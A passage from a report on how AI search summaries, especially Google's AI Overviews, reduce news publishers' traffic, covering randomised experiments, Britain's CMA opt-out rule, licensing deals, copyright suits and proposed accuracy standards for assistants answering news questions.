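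None of these studies measures whether AI summaries have changed a population's views. The eight-week persuasion experiment followed real use for longer than most, but every group used a chatbot, so Velez and colleagues could not compare ordinary AI use with none. A direct test would randomly assign people to get their news with or without AI summaries for several months. Some of the AI group would all use the same product, and the rest would be spread over several. The researchers would then compare which events people had heard of, which facts they got wrong and how far apart their opinions were.

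## What summaries cost news publishers

An AI summariser can explain a council vote only if somebody reported it, and many publishers pay for reporting with money from visits to their sites. Researchers have good measurements of how many visits Google's summaries replace across the whole web, but weaker ones for news.

### How a visit becomes money

A news site earns advertising money as soon as someone opens a story, usually a small sum for every thousand views. Xu and colleagues found adverts on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited in trending searches. The share was only 37% for politics and 29% for law and government, where more of the pages probably belong to public bodies or to outlets that depend on subscriptions.

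A visit can also benefit the outlet later. The reader may remember its name, go straight to its site next time and eventually subscribe, and the outlet learns what its audience wants to read, as Agarwal and Sen point out.

Suppose the reporter's evening on the story about the closing swimming pool costs the paper $300, and each visit earns 2 cents from adverts. The story then needs 15,000 visits to cover its cost. If one visitor in 2,000 also buys a $60 subscription, the average visit earns another 3 cents and the story needs only 6,000 visits. The paper spends $300 whether 6,000 people read the story or 600. A rewrite costs next to nothing, because the rewriter doesn't have to attend the meeting or phone the councillor.

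Other services reused publishers' work long before AI, and some of them sent publishers readers. Publishers' traffic fell when Google News dropped Associated Press stories and when it was unavailable in Spain, according to studies cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). But Google News mainly pointed people to articles, while an AI Overview can answer their question directly, so it could reduce publishers' traffic instead.

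### What happened when researchers hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured the effect of Overviews by deciding at random who saw them. Comparing traffic before and after Google launched Overviews can't isolate that effect, because other things changed at the same time. They paid 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer to install an extension and keep it for two weeks, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Outside the AI Mode group, more than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

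The table gives the main results, as reported by PPC Land, from the latest version of the study, revised in June 2026. These results cover the 41% of searches for which Google produced an Overview. An organic click is a visit to an outside site through an unpaid link.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no organic click | 73% | 54% |

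*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8% and raised the rate of zero-click searches by 34.5%. The April draft put these figures at 38% and 33%. When Google produced no Overview, the study's two groups clicked at about the same rate, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

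The effect of an Overview depended heavily on its position on the page. In the April draft, an Overview at the very top cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while one lower down made no difference. Google chose the positions, so differences between the searches may explain part of that contrast. More than four in five Overviews appeared at the top. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, and it is usually the page that best matches the search, so it is also the one most likely to have done the work behind the answer.

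Neither the number of searches nor clicks on sponsored links, which earn Google money, changed significantly. People rated Google search about 4 out of 5 and found information equally easy to get whether or not they saw Overviews. This is surprising, since most people who use AI say they do so for speed and ease. But a general rating at the end of the two weeks could miss a few seconds saved on each search. So the ratings are good evidence that people didn't miss the Overviews, and weaker evidence that the Overviews were useless.

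### What 1,000 searches lose

The 39.8% applies only to searches that produce an Overview. To find the loss across all searches, multiply the number of affected searches by the clicks lost on each. The April draft gives a rate of 42% and click figures of 0.61 and 0.38, so 1,000 searches lose

420 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 97 clicks

The June figures give slightly more than 100. In the April draft, people who saw ordinary Google pages averaged 0.63 clicks per search without an Overview, so the other 580 searches add about 365 clicks. Overviews therefore reduce total clicks from about 622 to 525, or by 16%.

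Over the two weeks, people who saw Overviews also made fewer organic clicks in total, about 51 each compared with about 60 for people who didn't, a difference of about 15%. Those totals include clicks from any extra searches that Overviews might have encouraged.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated the effect on Wikipedia by comparing search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. Google made Overviews standard for Americans partway through that period, but not yet for people in Germany or France. English articles lost 5.5% of their search traffic relative to German ones and 4.8% relative to French ones, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated the fall at about 15%, a figure that other researchers still cite.

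The new figure is much smaller than 16%, but only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If American readers account for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by 12% to 14%. The true American figure is probably lower, because Google launched Overviews in many other countries later in 2024. Google also showed Overviews less often in 2024 than it does now.

The experiment was limited to fairly active internet users recruited through a paid survey site, and it left out phones. It also counted clicks to every kind of website, so it doesn't show what news sites lost.

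### The people sent to AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual, according to PPC Land. They also rated search more than a point lower on the five-point scale. Many uninstalled the extension or added another one that got round it.

The dropouts make the click figures hard to interpret. People who like to visit websites had the most reason to leave, so those who stayed may have clicked less from the start, which would exaggerate AI Mode's effect. But the researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, even if the person asked five questions in it. This understates the effect, because it makes AI Mode's clicks per search look higher than they were.

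The researchers also sent people to AI Mode for every search, even for a shop's opening hours. People who choose AI Mode probably use it for questions that suit it, and might click even less than the participants did. So the results suggest that a more conversational Google would send fewer visitors to other sites, but not how many fewer.

### What people click and what they say they click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, a year before the experiment. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. Without a summary, they clicked a result on 15% of visits. The combined 9% is 40% lower than 15%, which is almost exactly the drop in the experiment.

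That match is partly luck. Pew did not assign summaries at random, as the experiment did, and Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. Pew also checked which searches had summaries by rerunning them in April, so it may have recorded some that users never saw. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

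Pew found summaries on 18% of searches, less than half the rate in the experiment ten months later. The methods differ, but if Google is showing Overviews on more searches, publishers will lose more clicks even if the number lost per Overview stays the same. At Pew's 2025 rate, Overviews would have removed about 41 clicks per 1,000 searches instead of 97.

Surveys give a different impression of how many people click. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original news source from an AI chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of the gap between chatbots and search is because only 9% of people in these markets use chatbots for news. This suggests that about 44% of those users (4 out of 9) say they always or often click through.

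The Reuters Institute acknowledges that people may misremember their clicks or give the answer that sounds better. Publishers' traffic suggests that chatbot links matter little so far. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that AI products supply an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 biggest US news sites. Only Reuters (1.7%) and *The Hill* (1.1%) get more than 1%.

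Chatbot users who click are more likely than search users to want to check a claim or find out about its source, and less likely to want more detail (51% against 59%). Accurate, well-sourced answers could therefore reduce their visits further, which would help readers but hurt publishers.

### How often news searches produce an Overview

News publishers are better protected than the averages suggest, because Google limits Overviews on many news topics. In the spring 2026 test by Xu and colleagues, Overviews appeared for 7.5% of trending searches about politics, 9.6% of those about law and government, and 26.2% of those about business and finance. Across all topics, they appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 73.4% of those starting with "why".

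If an Overview removes as many clicks from a news search as from any other, Overviews would remove about 17 clicks per 1,000 political searches and about 149 per 1,000 searches phrased as questions. The loss would then fall mostly on explanatory journalism, such as an article on why a government collapsed, and much less on reports of the collapse.

In the June version of the study, Overviews clearly reduced clicks when people were looking for information, but the effect was too small to detect when they were looking for a particular site. A newspaper that people search for by name probably loses fewer clicks to Overviews than one they find while looking for an answer.

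### What has happened to news traffic

Publishers have lost far more search traffic than these calculations predict. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The previous year's fall was half as steep. If both figures cover the same sites, search visits have roughly halved in two years.

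Some publishers report worse losses. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, and DMG gave it while trying to persuade the regulator.

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over the two years before March 2026, referrals from search engines fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% for medium-sized sites and by 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Large papers have more readers who use their apps or type in their addresses, and the links in AI answers go mostly to well-known outlets.

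But search is only part of the explanation. Tobitt compared monthly visits to the 50 biggest news sites in the United States in July 2024 and July 2026. Total visits fell by 37% and visits from search by 42%. Search supplied about a third of the total, so visits from everywhere else must have fallen by about 35%. An Overview can't directly prevent a visit by someone who would have typed in the paper's address. If search visits had also fallen by 35%, they would have ended about 12% higher than they did. That difference is much closer to the experiment's 16% than to the full 42%.

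This comparison is rough because a reader who never discovers a site through search won't come back to it directly either. The fall also looks worse because it is measured from July 2024, an exceptional month for American news, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. The same 50 sites had 4.0 billion visits in July 2023, 4.9 billion in July 2024 and 3.1 billion in July 2026, so over three years they lost just over a fifth. Tobitt lists other possible causes, including a shift towards social media and individual creators. The top 50 leaves out sites that shrank so much that they dropped out of it, which hides some of the loss.

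Not every publisher has lost readers. *Le Monde* says its audience hasn't dropped since Overviews arrived in France (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). Traffic from its app and a growing number of subscribers make that hard to interpret, and France got Overviews much later than other countries. PPC Land reports that search engines' share of publishers' page views in Africa rose from 41% to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, while it fell by five points in Southeast Asia, Southern Europe and Latin America.

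### Google's reply

Google disputes that its summaries have cut traffic to the web. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" year over year. She said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits that don't end with a quick return to the results page. She also said that people search more because of AI and click when they want to go deeper, and that some sites lose visitors because people increasingly prefer forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. She called reports of dramatic declines flawed, partly because some traffic had fallen before AI features arrived.

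Reid gave no numbers for clicks or searches, so outsiders can't check the central claim. She was also writing in August 2025, before the latest and steepest falls.

The experiment tested two parts of her argument. If Overviews mostly removed worthless visits, the remaining visits should have been better. In the June version, people who saw Overviews spent no longer on the sites they visited, and were just as likely to leave within seconds or press the back button. Agarwal and Sen also found no sign that Overviews made people search more. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of a fifth, but people who saw Overviews still made fewer clicks in total.

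Reid's point about changing tastes has better support. In Tobitt's figures, American visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, rose by 179% between July 2023 and July 2026, and its visits from search almost quadrupled. So Google could be sending out a stable number of clicks while newspapers receive fewer. Two weeks of data from 770 people also can't rule out that AI will slowly lead people to search more.

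Google is sending news publishers fewer readers, though its defenders also point out that its share of their visits is steady. The share can stay steady while visits fall because publishers' total traffic is shrinking. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search* reports that search supplied 19% of visits to 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, about the same as in 2019. But that figure includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching. Between 2023 and late 2025, ordinary web search fell from 51% to 27% of the visits Google sent to news publishers, according to PPC Land. In the year to November 2025, visits from Discover fell by 21% and those from search fell by 33%, according to the University of Oxford.

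### From fewer visits to poorer answers

Several researchers worry about a feedback loop in which summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites, publishers earn less and report less, and AI summarisers then have less to draw on. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before.

Random assignment has shown that Overviews reduce clicks. This almost certainly lowers advertising income for sites that sell adverts, but Agarwal and Sen did not measure revenue, and nobody seems to have measured the loss across news publishers. Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which blames Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, though advertising income can fall for other reasons. Publishers with licensing deals recover some of the lost income through payments from AI companies.

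Publishers have also cut staff and blamed falling traffic. Business Insider dismissed about 21% of its employees in 2025, and its chief executive cited "extreme traffic drops outside of our control", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by Claremont McKenna College. The site's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Overviews reached all American users only in May 2024, so the fall may have begun before they had any effect. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) also links falling traffic to layoffs and mergers, but nobody has worked out how many of those jobs would have survived without AI. Lower income probably leads to less reporting, since wages are a large part of what reporting costs, but it is unknown how much of the damage comes from summaries.

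The claim that less reporting will make AI answers worse is still a conjecture. The closest evidence is that Overviews were shorter and vaguer for American counties with little local journalism. But those counties may have less written about them in general, and their newspapers mostly declined before AI search existed. Xu and colleagues suggest that summarisers short of good pages would turn to social media posts, making their answers less accurate. They didn't measure this, and in their data Overviews cited such posts much less often than ordinary search results did.

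The loop could also slow down on its own. If answers became noticeably worse, some readers would go back to news sites, and Google would have a reason to pay for reporting or send more visitors to it. But readers can't easily notice a story that nobody covered. If the local paper stops sending anyone to council meetings, an assistant may explain the pool's closure from the council's press release, and the answer will read just as smoothly.

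Publishers could withhold their pages, and British regulators have pressed for a way to keep them out of Overviews. Agarwal and Sen think that an opt-out alone won't bring the visits back. A publisher that withdraws its article still competes with an Overview written from other people's pages, and the links inside Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks in their data. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost total traffic, possibly because fewer people saw their names in AI answers.

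## Opt-outs, licences and lawsuits

A publisher that doesn't want AI summarisers to use its work for free can block their crawlers, withdraw from Google's AI features, sell a licence or sue. Each option covers only part of the process that turns an article into an AI answer.

| Step | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block an AI crawler in robots.txt | Whether a crawler that obeys the file collects new pages | Crawlers that ignore the file, copies on other sites, text already in a model |
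| Add "Google-Extended" to robots.txt | Whether Google trains its models on the pages or uses them in the Gemini assistant | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Switch off AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners | Whether the pages feed or appear in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI parts of Google Discover | Training, and summaries written from other sites |
| Remove pages from Google search | Everything Google search shows of them | Nothing within Google search, but the ordinary visits go too |
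| Sell a licence | Price and terms for one AI company | Every other AI company |
| Sue | Possibly damages or a court order | Facts, which copyright does not protect |

Google added the switch in Search Console only in June 2026. Before that, it could use a publisher's pages in Overviews even if the publisher had refused to let it train AI on them, according to testimony in an American antitrust case described by Columbia Journalism Review. In practice, a newspaper that wanted to stay out of Overviews had to leave Google search as well.

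### What the British regulator ordered

The change came from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google treats others without first proving that the company broke the law. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed what it called a world-first rule on how Google uses publishers' work. The rule protects any publisher, British or foreign, whose pages Google uses in AI answers to people in the UK.

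Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI search features and from its other AI products, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why this right also covers fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. Publishers feared that Google would otherwise fine-tune its search models on articles it could no longer use as sources. Google replied that fine-tuning has nothing to do with lost traffic and that letting publishers opt out of it could make its ranking of search results worse. The CMA decided that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but Google doesn't have to remove articles that its models have already learned from.

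The CMA also tried to close some loopholes in the rule. Google may not rank a site lower for opting out, in Britain or elsewhere, or pay another company to crawl pages that a publisher has withheld. Google may still use open-source datasets, which often contain copies of news articles. Many publishers objected to that exception, but the CMA kept it because anyone can use such datasets.

Google also has duties to publishers that stay in. It must take reasonable steps to credit their work clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach it. It must report how often people see and click a publisher's links in AI features, and mark the visits that come from those features so that a newspaper, for example, can check whether those readers stay or subscribe. The CMA dropped its proposal that Google publish accuracy figures, partly because rivals would not have to do the same.

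Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold single pages. It said this needed more engineering. It must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, then once a year if the CMA is satisfied.

The CMA rejected or postponed several stronger measures. Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves and see what it collected. The CMA thought this would work about as well as its own rule but would burden Google more. It also refused to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because it thought more choices would make the controls harder to use. It decided to wait 12 months before considering whether Google should have to pay publishers on fair terms, though it may start sooner if the opt-out doesn't help them negotiate.

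A second rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features, and to give notice of important changes. This matters to publishers that opt out because they then appear on Google only through ordinary links.

Both rules apply only to Google, not to OpenAI, Microsoft or Perplexity. During the consultation, Google complained that it would face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals.

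### What Google has built, and who uses it

Google began testing its switch with some British site owners on the day the CMA announced the rule. It made the switch available worldwide on 31 August, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*. A site that opts out receives no visits from AI features, but its ranking elsewhere does not change, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Sites are opted in by default, and PPC Land points out that small publishers are the least likely to notice the switch and learn what it covers.

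The switch does not affect training, so a publisher that wants to keep its work out of both AI answers and AI training has to use Google-Extended as well. Until single-page controls arrive, a publisher can't easily withhold one exclusive story from AI answers and leave the rest of its site in, though it can register a section of the site separately and give that section its own setting.

Google does not seem to have published how many sites have opted out, but publishers' accounts suggest that few news sites have. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" because publishers did not know how many visits they would lose. *The Economist* had not tested the switch either. Google had told publishers how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how often anyone clicked. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet,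 Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that in early November, a month before the British deadline, Google had nothing to announce about more data. Google has not confirmed that publishers outside Britain will get click figures.

Better information should come from Google's reports to the CMA, which must include data on the use of each control. The CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary.

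Google has meanwhile made it more attractive for publishers to stay in its AI answers. It has added more links to them and lets readers choose outlets they want to see more often. It has also begun to place Top Stories, its row of current news articles, inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026) warns in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that a newspaper that opts out may lose that spot too. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough readers to keep them in without paying them.

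### Why leaving alone rarely pays

Search Engine Land points out that a commercial site opting out gives up its place to competitors, because the summary still appears on the results page. The same happens with news, because several outlets usually cover an event.

Suppose two newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Post*, both report that the council is closing the swimming pool, and 1,000 people ask Google why. The click rates roughly follow Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but the rest is invented. Without an Overview, the searches produce 620 clicks, which the papers share equally. With an Overview, they produce 340 clicks on ordinary results, also shared equally, and 30 on links in the Overview, split between the papers it draws on. If both papers opt out, Google has nothing to write from and shows no Overview.

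| | *Post* stays | *Post* leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ***Courier* stays** | *Courier* 185, *Post* 185 | *Courier* 200, *Post* 170 |
| ***Courier* leaves** | *Courier* 170, *Post* 200 | *Courier* 310, *Post* 310 |

Each paper does best if both leave. But if the *Courier* leaves and the *Post* doesn't, the *Courier* loses 15 clicks and the *Post* gains them. Leaving makes sense for each paper only if it is confident the other will leave too.

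In practice there is usually a third source, such as a free site that has rewritten the story. Google can then write its Overview from the rewrite even if both papers leave, so neither gets 310 clicks. If the Overview's 30 clicks are split equally among its sources, a paper that leaves gets 170 clicks, while a paper that stays gets 180 if the other stays and 185 if the other leaves, so staying is better in both cases.

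When a publisher opts out, an assistant can often find a substitute for its reporting. In the February test on BBC stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got nine in ten questions right without linking to the BBC. But those stories are unusually easy to replace. If only one reporter attended a council meeting and nobody has copied the story, the paper's withdrawal could leave the assistant with little to summarise, or with only the council's press release.

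For the same reason, there is a limit to what Google would pay. It would lose almost nothing if only the *Courier* withdrew and the *Post* remained, so the *Courier* can't ask for much. Without either paper, Google might be unable to produce the Overview at all, so the two could ask for more if they negotiated together. However, competing newspapers that agree to withhold their work from a customer risk breaking competition law unless the authorities allow it.

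The CMA foresaw part of this problem. It gave the opt-out to foreign publishers too, partly so that a British newspaper that opted out would not lose readers to rivals that couldn't. But rivals can still choose to stay in. Some respondents to the consultation argued that Overviews are so prominent that publishers won't dare to opt out, and wanted the CMA to move straight to payment terms. The CMA replied that the rule will help to correct the imbalance and that it will monitor whether publishers get fair payment. The incentives in the example suggest the critics are probably right about most news that several outlets cover. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* calls the opt-out a "theoretical right".

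### One site that left

The best-known test of the switch covered only one site. Shepard (2026), in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, describes taking a search-marketing site out of Google's AI features for 28 days. Its pages had been appearing in those features 500 to 1,000 times a day, about a tenth of all its appearances in Google search. Its appearances in the AI features fell to zero within an hour.

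Shepard compared the site's total clicks while it was in and out of AI features, and estimated that those features had been supplying about 21% of its clicks from search. Clicks on its ordinary results also seemed to fall, by about 2%, while the site was out. He suggests that people are more likely to click on a site they see twice on the same page.

By his own figures, these percentages are based on very few clicks. If 500 to 1,000 appearances are a tenth of the total, and about 0.4% of all appearances lead to a click, the site gets 20 to 40 search clicks a day, and AI features would account for four to eight of them. The drop on ordinary results would be less than one click a day, which could easily be chance. The test also had no comparison site, and Shepard had worked to get his pages into AI answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks.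 Shepard warns against applying his numbers to other sites.

The test does support the assumption behind the two-newspaper example. Overviews kept appearing on the same searches after the site opted out, as Shepard confirmed to Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, and there was no sign that the site regained the lost clicks through ordinary results. A large newspaper could run a much better test by opting out a random half of its articles, once Google lets publishers opt out individual pages.

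### Licensing deals

Under a licence, an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, usually to show extracts and links in answers and sometimes to train models. OpenAI signed a deal with the Associated Press in July 2023 and later added Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, among others. News Corp's deal is reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. That is close to 1% of the newspaper's annual revenue, so even one of the largest known deals could replace little of its income from readers and advertisers.

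Microsoft pays publishers whose work contributes to Copilot's answers, according to The Keyword. Google had long resisted paying for AI summaries, but in December 2025 it started a pilot with a small group of outlets. By June 2026 it was exploring other kinds of AI partnership, according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026).

Google's offers may come with a condition that weakens the British opt-out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, cites a report that Google has threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opt out of AI Overviews. Some such condition is normal, since nobody pays for articles they aren't allowed to use. But a publisher that appears in the AI features without a deal is unpaid, and was supposed to be able to get paid by threatening to leave. A publisher that signs gives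 up that threat for the length of the contract. The CMA's rule is meant partly to stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to take part in its AI products alongside search, so the regulator may have to decide whether such a condition is an ordinary term of sale or an improper incentive.

A licence fee can make up for lost advertising, but not for the other benefits of a visit. Agarwal and Sen add that such fees could leave publishers dependent on Google, which they think may explain why sites such as Reddit have hesitated to renew their deals. Still, licensed outlets seem to receive more links from the company that pays them, so a deal can also bring some visits.

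### What American courts have ruled

Copyright protects an article's wording but not the facts in it. An AI company can copy an article when it trains a model, when its search tool fetches the page, and when the answer repeats the reporter's sentences, and a court could rule differently on each. American companies mostly rely on "fair use", a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new work serves a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

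The first big rulings on training language models concerned books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after that ruling, another judge found for Meta because the writers who sued had shown too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. News publishers may find market harm easier to prove, because people can read an AI answer about the day's events instead of visiting a newspaper.

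The leading news case is the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. In spring 2025 a New York judge let its main copyright claims go ahead. A November 2025 ruling is more relevant to summaries. It came in a suit against the AI company Cohere by a group of publishers including Condé Nast, the *Atlantic* and the *Guardian*. The judge refused to dismiss the claim that Cohere's summaries infringe copyright even when they don't copy articles word for word, because some closely followed the originals' structure and expression. Both rulings let claims continue without deciding who wins. News Corp's Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024 over its use of their articles in answers.

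Agarwal and Sen think their experiment could help courts judge market harm, since it measures how far an AI answer replaces visits to the source, but they say it can't show whether a particular answer is too similar to an article. This matters for news because if an assistant writes in its own words that the council voted five to four to close the pool, the local paper probably has no copyright claim, even if only its reporter found out the vote. A publisher could win a case about training and still be unable to stop short, accurate summaries.

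Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025, arguing mainly that Google abuses its power in search by making publishers supply material for its summaries. This argument avoids the problem that copyright doesn't protect facts, but Penske has to prove harm to competition, and Google can now point to the new opt-out, which didn't exist when Penske sued.

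### The European investigation

The European Commission is examining an issue similar to the one Penske raised. In the summer of 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the Commission that Overviews reduced publishers' readership and revenue, and that most publishers could not opt out without leaving Google search, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In December 2025, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google's use of publishers' work for AI breaks EU competition law.

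The opt-out switch Google began testing in June 2026 addresses part of that complaint. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). If the Commission accepts that publishers can now refuse freely, the main remaining issue is payment. If it concludes that opting out harms publishers too much to be a real choice, it could demand changes to the switch or to the way Google presents its summaries.

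A 2019 EU copyright directive let press publishers refuse certain online uses of their work or ask for a fee. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right, and they recommended mandatory licensing instead of an opt-out. AI companies would then have to pay whether or not a given publisher could afford to withhold its work.

### Who gets the money

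The publishers known to have deals are mostly large national newspapers, magazine groups and news agencies. Agarwal and Sen expect this pattern to continue because small publishers lack bargaining power, so licensing could concentrate money and visibility among outlets that already have plenty of both. AI companies also have a practical reason to prefer large publishers, because a contract with a town paper costs about as much to negotiate as one with a national paper and covers far fewer articles.

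Paying publishers each time an answer cites them would avoid separate negotiations, but it would still favour large outlets. The story about the pool cost the paper $300 to report, so at 1 cent per citation it would need 30,000 citations to pay for itself. A small town won't ask enough questions about its pool to reach that number, while a national paper's election story might be cited hundreds of thousands of times. AI answers also cite well-known outlets more often, so the payment for a local paper's original reporting could go to a larger site that rewrote it.

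Local papers' one advantage is that they often publish the only account of an event, which is when withholding an article has the most effect. From March 2027, a paper in Britain should be able to keep its exclusive stories out of Google's AI features and leave everything else in. That would stop Google using the paper's own page, but not a copy on another site. Each story is also worth so little to Google that the paper is unlikely to win a contract by withholding it.

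A fund that paid publishers according to how many reporters they employ would send more money to towns like this one, because the payments would not depend on how many people ask about their reporting. AI companies have little commercial reason to offer such terms, so a fund would probably need a law or a regulator behind it. Someone would also have to decide which organisations count as news publishers, and a government that helped decide would gain some influence over the press.

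## How assistants should answer news questions, and who should check

Opt-outs, licences and lawsuits determine whose reporting an AI summariser can use and who gets paid for it. Even if publishers won on all of these, readers would still get stale death tolls and politicians' claims presented as facts. Improving the answers requires standards, and people outside the companies to check whether the answers meet them. Most of the standards can be drawn from the audits, because nearly every failure they measured suggests a rule that would have prevented it.

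### Nine rules and what they cost

| What the assistant should do | How to test it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search before answering | Ask about a fact that changed this week, without a date or the word "latest" | Slower and more expensive answers |
| Link the original report | Open each link and check that it supports the sentence and leads to the outlet that did the reporting | More searching, and some links behind paywalls |
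| Date each fact | Ask the same question every day during a running story | A few words per fact |
| Keep qualifiers | Compare the answer with its source, looking for lost words such as "proposed" | Longer, duller sentences |
| Attribute opinions | Ask about a disputed policy and count opinions with no named holder | Length |
| Report disagreement among sources | Ask on a day when reliable outlets give different figures | Length, and the risk of taking a weak source too seriously |
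| Correct false premises | Change one detail in a true question, and mix in unaltered questions | Needless corrections |
| Admit when nothing reliable turned up | Ask about invented events and real ones | Fewer answers |
| Use outlets in the event's own language | Ask the same question in two languages | Translation errors, and links the reader can't read |

Some of these rules matter most when an answer has a genuine link. In the broadcasters' audit, Copilot gave a Canadian journalist an outdated answer, that NATO had 30 members and Sweden had not yet joined. The answer matched the 2023 article it linked to, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. A check that only compared the answer with the linked article would have missed the error.

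Assistants can present an opinion as fact or attribute it to someone who did not express it. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, stating a politician's opinion from an interview as fact. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, though SVT had not criticised him. The test therefore has to check both that opinions are attributed and that the attributions are correct.

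The rule about admitting ignorance needs a scoring system that rewards it. Suppose an auditor gives one point for a right answer and none for "I found nothing reliable", and takes off *c* points for a wrong answer. An assistant whose answer has a probability *p* of being right gains by giving it only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the assistant should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of four points, only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Auditors would have to choose the penalty, *c*, and a wrong death toll surely deserves a larger one than a wrong film release date. They would also have to count needless refusals, or a product that answered nothing would look flawless.

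The rule to use local-language outlets is the most likely to backfire. It should help in Hindi, where models seem to fall back on English pages. In Russian and Mandarin it would probably bring in more state media, since Carragher and Carley found that AI systems favour state-controlled outlets when people ask in a country's own language. An assistant could reduce that risk by stating who controls an outlet. The State Media Monitor, a hand-compiled census, already classes 298 of the sites in Carragher and Carley's data as state-controlled.

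### One question, answered badly and well

Suppose the roof of the town's swimming pool collapses on a Tuesday evening, a month after the pool closed. At nine the next morning, a resident asks an assistant how many children were hurt when the roof fell in during a swimming lesson. Someone on social media had wrongly assumed there was a lesson.

By then the *Courier* has a story from 10.40 the night before, in which the fire service reports three people hurt. A free site has rewritten it without giving a time. At 7.30 in the morning, the regional broadcaster reported that the hospital had treated four people, all of them contractors. A councillor is blaming cuts to maintenance. A poor answer, with a link to the free site, might read:

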